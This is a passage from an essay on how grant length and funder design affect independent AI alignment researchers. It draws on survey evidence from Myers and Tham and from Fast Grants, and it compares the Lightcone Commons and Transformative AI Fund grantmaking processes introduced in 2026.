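*In Research, Time is as Important as Money* reports that the HHMI study, despite its limits, encouraged NIH to offer several longer awards, some lasting seven years. An eight-year award for neuroscience continues after the fifth year only if a review is favourable. Michael Lauer, who then ran NIH's grants to outside researchers, liked the review because it made it easier to stop paying for unproductive work. NIH's general medical institute (NIGMS) also gives broad awards that generally last five years and are meant to provide stability and flexibility,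 according to its *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)*. About 80% of these awards are renewed, close to HHMI's rate.

### Checking progress during a long grant

A review in the middle of a long grant only helps if the reviewers can recognise progress before there are results. Ricón argues in Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* (2021) that they usually can. He can't think of any long project that would have been impossible to assess along the way. The Human Genome Project took over a decade but produced many intermediate results. Even a mathematician who has spent a year failing to solve a problem can show the attempts to people who have done similar work. Too few failed attempts might be a bad sign.

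Ricón therefore thinks Manso's model leaves out an important option, because the employer in it sees only whether each period ended in success or failure. A reviewer who can also see how somebody worked can distinguish a researcher who explored and failed from one who did nothing. In the six-month example, the funder could then renew grants for the risky agenda and stop paying people who had done nothing, without promising anybody a full year in advance.

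One of Ricón's examples shows why some promise of later funding is still useful. A biologist needs five years to develop a cheaper laboratory test and another five to use it for a major discovery. The test alone looks unimpressive, so reviewers who don't know the larger plan may refuse the second grant. Expecting this, the biologist may choose a less valuable project that fits into five years. Ricón proposes a grant that covers the whole plan, with the second five years guaranteed if the test works.

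Theoretical alignment research is harder to divide up this way, because a theorist may not know in advance which definition or theorem will be needed. Reviewing it also takes expertise, so Habryka had to rely on referees for Kosoy's work. But at the Long-Term Future Fund's rate of $60 an hour, an expert could spend five hours on Nadia's notebook for $300, or 1% of her living costs for another six months. If the expert could tell whether her failed attempts were worth making, the review would be a cheap way to support slow work without paying for idleness. The difficulty would be finding an expert with five free hours before her money ran out.

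## What researchers say they would do with longer grants

The scientists in the Howard Hughes and Leibniz studies received both more time and more money, so it was hard to tell what the extra time did. For *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, the economists Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham, both at Harvard Business School, surveyed researchers about imaginary grants, varying length and size separately.

Between October 2022 and March 2023, the survey went by email to about 132,000 professors at some 150 of the US universities that spend the most on research. The analysis used answers from 4,175 people in all major fields, including the humanities. Of these, 59% had tenure, 22% were working towards it, and most of the rest had posts that don't lead to it.

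Only 3.3% of the people Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey. To check whether the professors who answered were unusual, they randomly varied the incentives and reminders they sent. About 1.9% took part with no encouragement and 4.5% with the most. They used this variation to test whether willingness to take part was related to people's answers, and found little sign that it was.

### Imaginary grants of random size and length

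Each professor imagined suddenly receiving a grant of between $100,000 and $2 million, with two to ten years to spend it on any research they liked. They picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make. The last two columns below are in percentage points and are calculated from the economists' estimates.

| Change | Share choosing it | Effect of doubling the length | Effect of doubling the money |
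|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Everyone had to choose two changes, so the figures show how priorities shifted. Of the ten effects Myers and Tham tested, only the two on speed and the effect of money on expanding ongoing projects remained convincing after they corrected for multiple tests. They think professors with longer and larger grants cared less about speed because much of the hurry in science is a race for funding. If so, Nadia, the hypothetical alignment researcher who finished her grant with a quick side experiment, behaved much as professors do.

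Longer grants in this experiment didn't include more money, so doubling the length from three years to six halves the yearly budget if the professor spends the money evenly. A funder who lengthens a grant but keeps the yearly budget the same also increases the grant's total size. Adding the effects of length and size gives a rise of 2.0 points for riskier projects and a fall of 5.6 points for speed.

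These effects are small for such large changes to a grant. The broad NIGMS awards last roughly 30% longer than R01s and provide 15% less money in total. By the economists' estimates, these differences would change the share of professors choosing any one of the five options by only about one percentage point.

### The difference tenure made

The average effect on risk-taking combines opposite responses from professors with and without tenure. In one analysis, doubling a grant's length raised the share choosing riskier projects by about 2.9 percentage points among tenured professors and lowered it by about 3.6 points among those without tenure. The response was weakest among people whose posts don't lead to tenure.

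Tenured professors were also more willing to take risks, whatever the grant. Offered an average grant, 59% of them would pursue riskier projects, compared with 47% of those without tenure. That 12-point gap is about as large as the difference between the grants that encouraged risk least and most, since the estimated share of tenured professors who would pursue riskier projects ranged from 50% to 63% across the grant sizes and lengths in the experiment. But the economists couldn't assign tenure at random. Tenured professors are usually older and have stronger reputations, and either could make a failure easier to bear.

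Myers told Nature that for a professor whose contract comes up for renewal every year or two, performing well before the next renewal matters more than whether a grant lasts five years or ten. The result also fits the Howard Hughes study, whose scientists mostly had tenure or were well on their way to it.

### What a longer grant is worth

In a second experiment, an anonymous donor offered each professor a choice of two grants. The economists stated the size and length of the shorter grant but only the length of the longer one, and asked how much money the longer grant would need to provide to be equally attractive. On average, the shorter grant was worth $782,000 over 3.5 years, and professors found $607,000 over eight years equally attractive. They would therefore give up $175,000, or 22% of the money, for another 4.5 years.

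Myers and Tham summarise these answers with a formula in which a grant's value is proportional to A^γ × D^(1−γ), where A is the amount and D the length in years. If γ were 1, length wouldn't matter. They estimate that γ is 0.767, so a 1% increase in money is worth more than three times as much as a 1% increase in length.

The typical real grant at these universities is $300,000 over three years. Professors would like a six-year grant of about $243,000 just as much ($300,000 × (3/6)^(0.233/0.767)). They would give up 19% of the money to have twice as long to spend it, even though their yearly budget would fall from $100,000 to about $40,500.

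A professor can accept that because someone else pays most of their salary. By the same formula, Nadia should be equally happy with $34,000 for six months or $27,500 for a year. But after spending $4,000 on computing, the one-year grant would leave her less than $2,000 a month to live on, and she needs $5,000. The formula was never meant for grants this small and short, or for people who live on them.

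The third of professors who expected to raise the least money per hour of fundraising would give up about $72,000 of an average grant for an extra year, compared with $47,000 for the third who expected to raise the most. Professors who relied more on grants for their salaries were less willing to give up money for extra time. Independent researchers live on their grants and often have few other funders to turn to, so they would probably value extra time highly but be unable to give up much money for it.

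### Whether a grant can provide its own security

The tenure result might mean that longer grants would do little for independent researchers, who have no job security. But a long grant that pays their living costs may itself be a form of job security.

These readings can be compared by looking at when somebody next decides a researcher's future. For a professor without tenure, that is when the grant ends or when the university next reviews the job, whichever comes first. Such professors typically had about two and a half years until their tenure decision or worked on contracts of about that length, so extending a grant from three years to six doesn't postpone the next decision for them, though it does postpone it by three years for a tenured professor.

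An independent researcher has no employer, so the only deadline that matters is the end of the grant, as it is for a tenured professor. Under the earlier assumptions about decision times, Nadia has to stop and write her renewal application four months into a six-month grant. With a two-year grant, she could work for 22 months first, which should give her more room for a risky problem.

She has much more to lose when the grant ends, though, because it pays all of her income, while grants paid only about 16% of the average salary in the survey. Even with two years of security, she may not take a risk that could leave her without an income in the third year.

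The data support the first reading for professors with insecure jobs. They can't show which reading is right for independent researchers, because everyone in the survey was a professor and no hypothetical grant lasted less than two years. Myers and Tham searched many characteristics for any that changed how grant length affected risk-taking. Tenure stood out, but the share of a professor's pay that came from grants did not. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a grant can itself provide security, because even a professor paid largely from grants works for a university that can end the job.

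The second reading still seems more plausible for a change from six months to two years, because the longer term postpones the date when the researcher could lose everything. Few academic funders offer anything like it. Among about 222,000 real grants to these universities, fewer than 1.5% lasted more than six years and were worth less than $1 million. Myers and Tham note that such grants might work as a kind of insurance.

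### The Fast Grants survey

A survey of scientists who received Fast Grants seems to show that better funding terms would change research dramatically. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, started Fast Grants in April 2020 to fund COVID-19 research. At the time, many researchers were waiting to hear whether they could use their federal grants for work on the pandemic (Fortune 2023).

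The founders describe the programme in a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants*. Applicants had to run their own labs or research programmes and already be working on COVID-19. The form took less than half an hour to complete, and the first successful applicants got their grants within 48 hours, though later rounds took up to two weeks. The programme raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants from over 6,000 applications. Grantees could redirect the money to any plausible COVID-19 research, and only had to send a paragraph each month and publish their results openly.

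Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, read the applications, and each worked for perhaps 20 to 40 hours. That is four to eight minutes per application, compared with roughly 3.4 hours at the Long-Term Future Fund. At least three people reviewed each successful application, but only one or two of them had to be enthusiastic. The founders doubted that more reviewing time would have changed many decisions, though universities had already vetted these lab heads.

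The founders later surveyed the recipients and reported that 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding "in an unconstrained fashion". In addition, 81% said their research would become more ambitious, 62% said they would work outside their usual field, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others consider unlikely.

The founders' account omits the full wording of the question and the number of people who answered. Asparouhova's *Understanding science funding in tech, 2011-2021* quotes the condition as "unconstrained, permanent funding". This differs from even a ten-year grant, because scientists with permanent funding would never have to apply for a renewal.

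Route Fifty's *Silicon Valley's New Obsession* (2022) reports that the researchers' answers convinced Collison that science needs more institutes that fund people rather than projects. He then helped found the Arc Institute, which gives scientists several years of unrestricted money so that they don't need outside grants.

### Why the two surveys seem to disagree

Professors in Myers and Tham's experiment could spend every grant on any research they liked, so the two economists measured the effect of making an unrestricted grant longer or larger. The founders of Fast Grants asked about removing restrictions. Both results can be correct if scientists care a lot about choosing their own problems and much less about whether a grant lasts four years or eight.

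The surveys are more alike in what people said they would do with the money. In the professors' survey, 53% named riskier projects as one of their two main changes, though about 40% would have done so if everyone had picked two of the five options at random. An unexpected, unrestricted grant may therefore encourage risk even if its exact length makes little difference.

Fast Grants recipients also had more reason to be frustrated. Many had struggled to get money for urgent work during the pandemic, and 57% spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, while professors in the national survey spent an average of 9% of their working time raising money. Humanities scholars who rarely need grants face few funding restrictions.

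The founders also asked about freeing all of a scientist's funding, perhaps permanently. This is a much bigger change, and it could alter what the scientist needs to do to keep a lab running. One more grant usually can't, because the average professor in the national survey expected to have nearly $1 million over the next five years without it. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who studies science funding, suggested to Nature that changing a single grant may not alter a scientist's overall incentives enough to change their behaviour. An independent researcher may have only one grant, so its terms may apply to all of their funding.

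### How stated intentions can mislead

Scientists can say they would take more risks without having to do so, and the answer makes them look good. Few would tell a funder that freedom would make them less ambitious, especially one that had just given them money. The Fast Grants founders had no comparison group, so they could not measure how much this bias raised their figures.

Random assignment gave Myers and Tham some protection against exaggerated answers. If every professor exaggerates their taste for risk by ten points, the difference between those offered long grants and those offered short ones stays the same. Each professor also saw only one grant in the first experiment, so they couldn't easily adjust their answers to fit the idea that longer grants encourage boldness.

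The economists checked some professors' stated salaries against public records and found that they mostly matched, which shows that respondents were paying attention. But respondents can answer honestly and still mispredict what they would do with a six-year grant. A professor who plans a risky project, for example, may drop it when a student needs a publication to get a job.

People may also misjudge what would have happened without a grant. In the Fast Grants survey, 64% said their project wouldn't have happened otherwise, but the founders think most of these researchers might have found the money eventually. Scientists may also already have more freedom than the 78% figure implies. Asparouhova cites an investigation of the life sciences that found some scientists win grants with safe proposals and spend part of the money on experimental ideas. Formal freedom would change less for these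 scientists than for those who keep strictly to their proposals.

Myers and Tham would have preferred to test real grants, but thought it would cost too much because the median grant is $300,000. Grants to individuals are cheaper. A fund could give 200 independent researchers $5,000 a month, randomly assigning half to a year of funding and half to six months. Evaluators who don't know the grant lengths could then rate how risky each person's chosen problem is. The extra six months would cost $3 million in total. By a standard calculation, the fund would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 20 percentage points in the share choosing risky problems. To have the same chance of detecting a rise of three points, about the effect of longer grants on tenured professors, it would need around 4,400 people in each group.

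## The funds that replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026

In summer 2026, as the Long-Term Future Fund prepared to close, two new funders began taking the kind of applications it had specialised in. Lightcone Commons, a platform started by Oliver Habryka, brings together several funders and paid part-time evaluators for a round about every three months. The Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched on 11 August, has full-time staff and takes applications at any time. People at the old fund had discussed both funding rounds and full-time staff as ways to reduce its delays.

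| | Lightcone Commons | Transformative AI Fund |
|---|---|---|
| When it decides | In rounds | Case by case |
| Who decides | Each funder, usually by following evaluators | The fund's own staff |
| Evaluators | Part-time, earning 2% of the money they direct | A full-time head, who is hiring an associate |
| Money at launch | $15–25 million expected in the first round | About $1 million |
| Usual size of grant | No set range | $10,000 to $150,000 |

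### How the S-Process allocates money

Lightcone Commons uses the S-Process, an allocation method that Andrew Critch and others developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Most of the money that fund gives away comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and an earlier programme, Lightspeed Grants, have together distributed over $100 million using the method.

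Each evaluator in the S-Process writes a funding order rather than voting on applications. The order lists where the first dollar should go, then the next, until the money runs out. The same applicant can appear more than once. For example, an evaluator might give the first $30,000 to Nadia, the hypothetical alignment researcher, because she can't work without it. The next $200,000 might go to a small organisation, and the $30,000 after that to Nadia again, to extend her grant from six months to a year.

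Funders also write funding orders, which can list evaluators as well as applicants. A funder with no time to read applications might let one evaluator direct the first $500,000 and a second direct the rest. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka estimates that delegating takes two or three hours for a funder who brings an evaluator they already trust and about ten hours for one who has to choose among evaluators they don't know, compared with about 50 hours for picking the grants directly.

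When two funders back the same applicant, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the amount that both are willing to give. The funder willing to give more pays the rest. Suppose Nadia asks for $60,000 to cover a year. Anna has $3 million to give in the round and would give Nadia up to $40,000, while Ben has $1 million and would give her up to $60,000.

| | Anna pays | Ben pays |
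|---|---|---|
| First $40,000, split 3 to 1 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Next $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Total | $30,000 | $30,000 |

Ben would have paid the full $60,000 on his own, so he now has $30,000 left for the next applicant on his list. If Anna had been keener than Ben, she would have paid $50,000 and he would have paid $10,000. Evaluators who recommend the same applicant split the cost in the same way, in proportion to the money that funders have let each of them direct.

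The rule is meant to stop funders from waiting for somebody else to pay, but it doesn't remove the temptation completely. Ben could pretend to be indifferent, let Anna pay the first $40,000 alone, and then privately send Nadia the other $20,000, which would save him $10,000 at Anna's expense. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the process a little, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. Whenever one funder changes an allocation, the others may change theirs, and the round ends only when everyone approves.

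For unusual research, the important difference between the S-Process and the Long-Term Future Fund is that the S-Process has no average score or veto. An application with scores of 5, 2 and 1 would have fallen below the old fund's threshold, an average of 2.9. In the S-Process, the evaluator who gave it a 5 can rank it first for funding, and it will get money if funders have let that evaluator direct enough. The other two evaluators can argue against the grant but can't block it.

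This is like giving every evaluator a supply of golden tickets. Wang's study of rejected AI papers is a reason for caution, because a single favourable reviewer there added almost nothing to the average score. But a platform evaluator who has spent an afternoon with the applicant may know much more than a conference reviewer.

### What Habryka changed for individuals

Mowshowitz has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times. In 2026, its evaluators had a nominal 30 hours for more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application. He has always worked more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, and still felt "starved for time", partly because the fund's procedures required evaluators to engage with every application several times.

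Habryka dropped that requirement. Evaluators on his platform can ignore subjects they don't know and have AI tools to help with the rest. A screening team first reads each application and gives it star ratings and subject tags. This should save a lot of time, but an applicant unknown to the evaluators may now depend heavily on the screeners' first impression. One commenter asked whether the platform's staff would in effect steer the money before any evaluator had seen the applications.

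Individuals gain more from the fiscal sponsorship that Habryka's team provides if their work counts as charitable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can't recommend money for an independent researcher who hasn't already found a sponsor. Habryka had doubted that he could pay anyone in India because of the country's restrictions on foreign donations. An applicant there suggested that the platform's company might be able to hire a researcher under contract instead of making a grant, since Indian law treats payment for services differently. Habryka thought this was a fair point and said he would look into it.

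### How long applicants wait

Applicants who just missed the first Lightcone Commons deadline in August had to wait three months longer for an answer than those who just met it. Funders have two months after each round to pay, and Habryka will ban any who don't. He told applicants to expect the money within a month, so the table gives both figures.

| Time of application | Wait for an answer | Wait for money, if funders take one month | Wait for money, if funders take two months |
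|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the deadline | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| Just after the deadline | 5 months | 6 months | 7 months |

A researcher who has just missed a deadline could apply for a renewal on the first day of a six-month grant and still run out of money before the next payment. Nadia's living costs for seven months are $35,000, slightly more than her first grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is even slower, with rounds that take six to eight months. In 2026, its deadline was in April and it expected to announce its main recommendations in September.

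When a commenter complained about waits of two to five months, Habryka replied that only the first round needed such an early deadline. He expected later waits to average about two months. He also hoped to start monthly rounds, probably in early 2027, and to cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

Both targets would leave little time for evaluation. With a round every three months, people who apply at random times wait an average of six weeks for the next deadline, so evaluators would have two or three weeks to decide. With monthly rounds, the average wait is about two weeks, which leaves a week at most. Evaluators who only need to update an existing funding order might decide that quickly, but many of them have other jobs, like those at the Long-Term Future Fund.

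Manifund's *grantmaking ai* describes a $1 million round in July 2026 with three reviewers and grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Applicants did not need a legal entity, and the organisers planned to announce decisions 15 days after the priority deadline.

Lightcone Commons had decided the grants in its first round by November, so people who applied just before the August deadline waited about three months at most, compared with the two months Habryka had planned.

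At the Transformative AI Fund's launch, EA Funds said that fast and reliable answers were a top priority but declined to give figures "before we can stand behind them". It promised to publish decision times in quarterly reports, the first due by the end of 2026, and warned that answers would be slower in the first few months. This is more honest than the promises on the Long-Term Future Fund's website, but an applicant with four months of savings still needs at least a rough range to plan around.

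Even with full-time staff, the new fund may not have more hours for grantmaking than the old one had. The associate will spend over 80% of their time on grantmaking. If the head of the fund, Lowe Lundin, spends half of his, they will have about 2,600 hours a year, compared with roughly 3,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. If applications continue at the old fund's recent rate of about 900 a year, each will get just under three hours, slightly less than before. But full-time staff will work on grants every week and be responsible for getting that work done, which would have prevented many of the old fund's worst delays.

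### Direct grants between rounds

Lightcone Commons covers part of the wait with direct grants. A funder gives a budget to a regrantor (the platform calls them "direct grantors"), who can make grants from it immediately without anyone's approval. If a recipient then wins money in the next round, the first part of that money refills the grantor's budget.

Suppose Nadia applies in early September, just after the deadline, and a direct grantor sends her $10,000 two weeks later. In January, the round awards her $34,000. The grantor's budget gets $10,000 back and Nadia gets the other $24,000. She receives the same total as she would have without the early grant, but she can start work in September. If the round awards her nothing, she keeps the $10,000 and the grantor has $10,000 less to give to others.

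The advance covers only two months of her living costs. To cover her costs for a seven-month wait, the grantor would have to advance $35,000, more than the grant itself. Habryka also expected few direct grants in the first round.

Reimbursement also rewards caution. A grantor who starts with $100,000 and gets back half of what they give can make about $200,000 of grants before the money runs out, since each round leaves half as much as the last. One who gets back 90% can make $1 million. The easiest way to get back 90% is to choose people the round's evaluators will obviously like, but those people are the least likely to need a bold early supporter. To counter this, Habryka encourages funders to partly reimburse grants that nearly succeeded in the round and to give larger budgets to grantors whose choices turn out very well.

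The Survival and Flourishing Fund had already used a version of this system, called speculation grants, and most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. But applicants also generally need a speculation grant to enter the fund's grant round, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Habryka removed this condition, so applicants can compete in the round even if no grantor notices them.

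### What happens at renewal

Neither new funder set a rule for renewals in its launch announcement. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, past grantees must submit a new application. This is discouraging for anyone with a long research agenda, because the evaluators change from round to round. Different people will probably read the new application, and they may disagree with those who approved the last one.

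Lightcone Commons could do much better. Habryka wants evaluators to stay from round to round and update the same funding order, and future evaluators will be able to see comments that earlier ones chose to share. Applicants can edit their applications at any time after submitting them. An evaluator who spent five hours on Nadia's notebook in one round would need to read only the new pages in the next. If Habryka introduces monthly rounds, the process would come close to the monthly continuation that some grantees proposed. But funders commit nothing beyond the current round and can leave at any time, so even a devoted evaluator can't promise Nadia another six months of funding.

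The Transformative AI Fund is less suited to long theoretical work because it pays for early-stage projects. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes its grantees as individuals, new organizations, and existing ones with new projects. A theorist in the fifth year of one agenda doesn't fit the intent of that description, even if the rules allow an application. EA Funds also believes that the field lacks organizations more than anything else, and hopes that small first grants will persuade more people to found them. An evaluator who shares this view may prefer Nadia's second application to include a plan to hire someone.

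EA Funds promises funding that is "tolerant of failure" and justifies this by hits-based giving. The Long-Term Future Fund also practiced hits-based giving, and this made it stricter about renewals. A fund can tolerate failure across its grants as a whole and still drop each person who fails. A researcher choosing between a safe problem and a risky one needs to know whether they could get a second grant if their first attempt failed.

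### Conflicts of interest

Many of the same people are involved in several of these funds. Habryka runs Lightcone Commons and evaluates for it. He was also an evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund, which put about $2 million into the first round. Caleb Parikh led the Long-Term Future Fund and runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which also contributed to the round. He evaluates for Lightcone Commons and advises the Transformative AI Fund.

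Habryka's organisation waived its fees on the old fund's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement. At the usual 5%, the fees would have been about $100,000. The commenter who had warned that many recipients would be friends of the people choosing them replied that the main risk was bias in where the money goes, and that fees were a smaller problem. The commenter also thought such conflicts were inevitable in a small field, and acceptable as long as people acknowledged them.

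Any evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund could veto a colleague's grant, but Habryka deliberately gave nobody on his platform the power to block another funder's grants. The main protection is that evaluators can see and criticise one another's funding orders, and funders can stop following an evaluator whose choices they dislike. This depends on funders reading the criticism, since someone who has spent two hours on the round probably won't know that an evaluator has listed a former housemate.

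The overlap also affects applicants nobody knows well. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* explains that funders, evaluators and direct grantors can all read an application by default, and that evaluators may publish their funding orders, including how much of a recommended grant was funded. Sharing this information helps against adverse selection, but it also makes it more likely that one evaluator's mistake will lead several funders to reject someone.

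### How the fee affects evaluators

Evaluators on the platform earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them. If funders had directed $20 million in equal shares through the seven evaluators Habryka had confirmed at launch, each would have earned about $57,000. He suggests spending at least 60 to 80 hours on a first round, and for that minimum the pay would be over $700 an hour, compared with $60 at the Long-Term Future Fund. The real figure is probably much lower, since evaluators may work more hours, large funders pay reduced fees and some funders choose grants themselves. Still, the pay should make good evaluators much easier to find than they were for Bergal.

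The fee depends on how much money evaluators direct, regardless of how carefully they spend it. An evaluator who recommends $340,000 for one organisation earns $6,800. Recommending ten researchers at $34,000 each earns the same amount for perhaps ten times the work, plus the work of assessing the applicants they reject. Evaluators who want to use their time well therefore have a reason to favour organisations, even if grants to individuals are slightly better.

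Habryka might answer that funders can see this happening and follow someone else. He does think many of the most effective grants are small, and a funder who agrees could also pay separately for reading small applications. This would cost about $200 per application at the old fund's hourly rate and its average of 3.4 hours.

Mowshowitz had a different worry, that controlling so much money would spoil his judgement and his conversations because people would tell him what they thought he wanted to hear. This hadn't happened during his years with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so he had become less concerned. He resists the temptation to spend all his time on grants by reminding himself that funders trust him because of his writing. The risk of people holding back criticism may be greater for an alignment researcher who evaluates colleagues, since a junior colleague will hesitate to criticise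 the theory of somebody who may rank them next quarter.

### Dependence on AI wealth

Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, planned to provide about $15 million of the roughly $24 million that Habryka listed for the first round. Tallinn's $10 million depended on other funders giving a combined $10 million. The other funders' minimum contributions came to $9.3 million without Moskovitz's $5 million, so the round might have lost $15 million if he had withdrawn.

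Both men may also be exposed to the same financial risk. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) that both have much of their wealth tied to AI. He wrote his questions for a strategy summit in October and published them in late November for Funding Strategy Week, a themed discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. His first question was how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher themselves.

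New donors will mostly add to this exposure. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated that $40 billion a year in giving depended on two stock market listings. Chen notes that Anthropic has since listed its shares. EA Funds cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give to all causes.

Another person Chen consulted suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That argument is reasonable for a donor deciding how to invest, since there would be more time to solve the problem, but it doesn't help a researcher who lives on grants. A second funder normally protects a researcher against a late or refused renewal, but not much if both funders lose most of their money in the same month. A funder could protect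 its grantees by keeping a year of their grants in cash, which would be $6 million for 100 people at $60,000 each.

### Whether the field has enough evaluators

Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants for a living, or close to it. Together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which Hazell expects to exceed $1 billion soon. 80,000 Hours warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money could take years to spend because there are too few people to direct it. Both want to recruit more grantmakers. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose staff it interviewed.

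If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17–33 million. The Long-Term Future Fund made about 170 grants a year per full-time worker. Even at that hurried pace, grants would have to average between $100,000 and $200,000 to spend the money, several times what a researcher needs for six months. A shortage of evaluators could therefore leave individual researchers short of funding even though the field has more money than it can spend.

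Evaluating 900 small-grant applications at 3.4 hours each would take more than 3,000 hours. At $60 an hour, that is about $184,000, or less than 0.02% of $1 billion. In its closing announcement, the old fund disputed that evaluator hours were the main obstacle, and EA Funds is more worried about the shortage of organisations. Both may be right about how to spend billions of dollars, but the small-grant applications would still take as long to evaluate.

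Mowshowitz expects the new donors to serve small and strange projects poorly without something like Lightcone Commons. Most are busy people whose expertise is in other fields, so they will tend to choose safe, easily explained grants or leave the choice to cautious institutions that all make the same mistakes. The platform could help, though Mowshowitz earns fees from it as an evaluator.

The Transformative AI Fund has staff for small grants but not much money. If its grants average $40,000, like the Long-Term Future Fund's most recent ones, its first $1 million will pay for 25, while the old fund made 159 in eleven months. It also can't count on Giving What We Can, one of the old fund's sources of donations. The charity explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that its good opinion of the old fund doesn't carry over to a new team. It approached eight possible funds and advisers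 about evaluating them in 2026, and only one, which works on nuclear weapons, was available and ready. It plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, and until then it will hold at least part of the money it has received since October.
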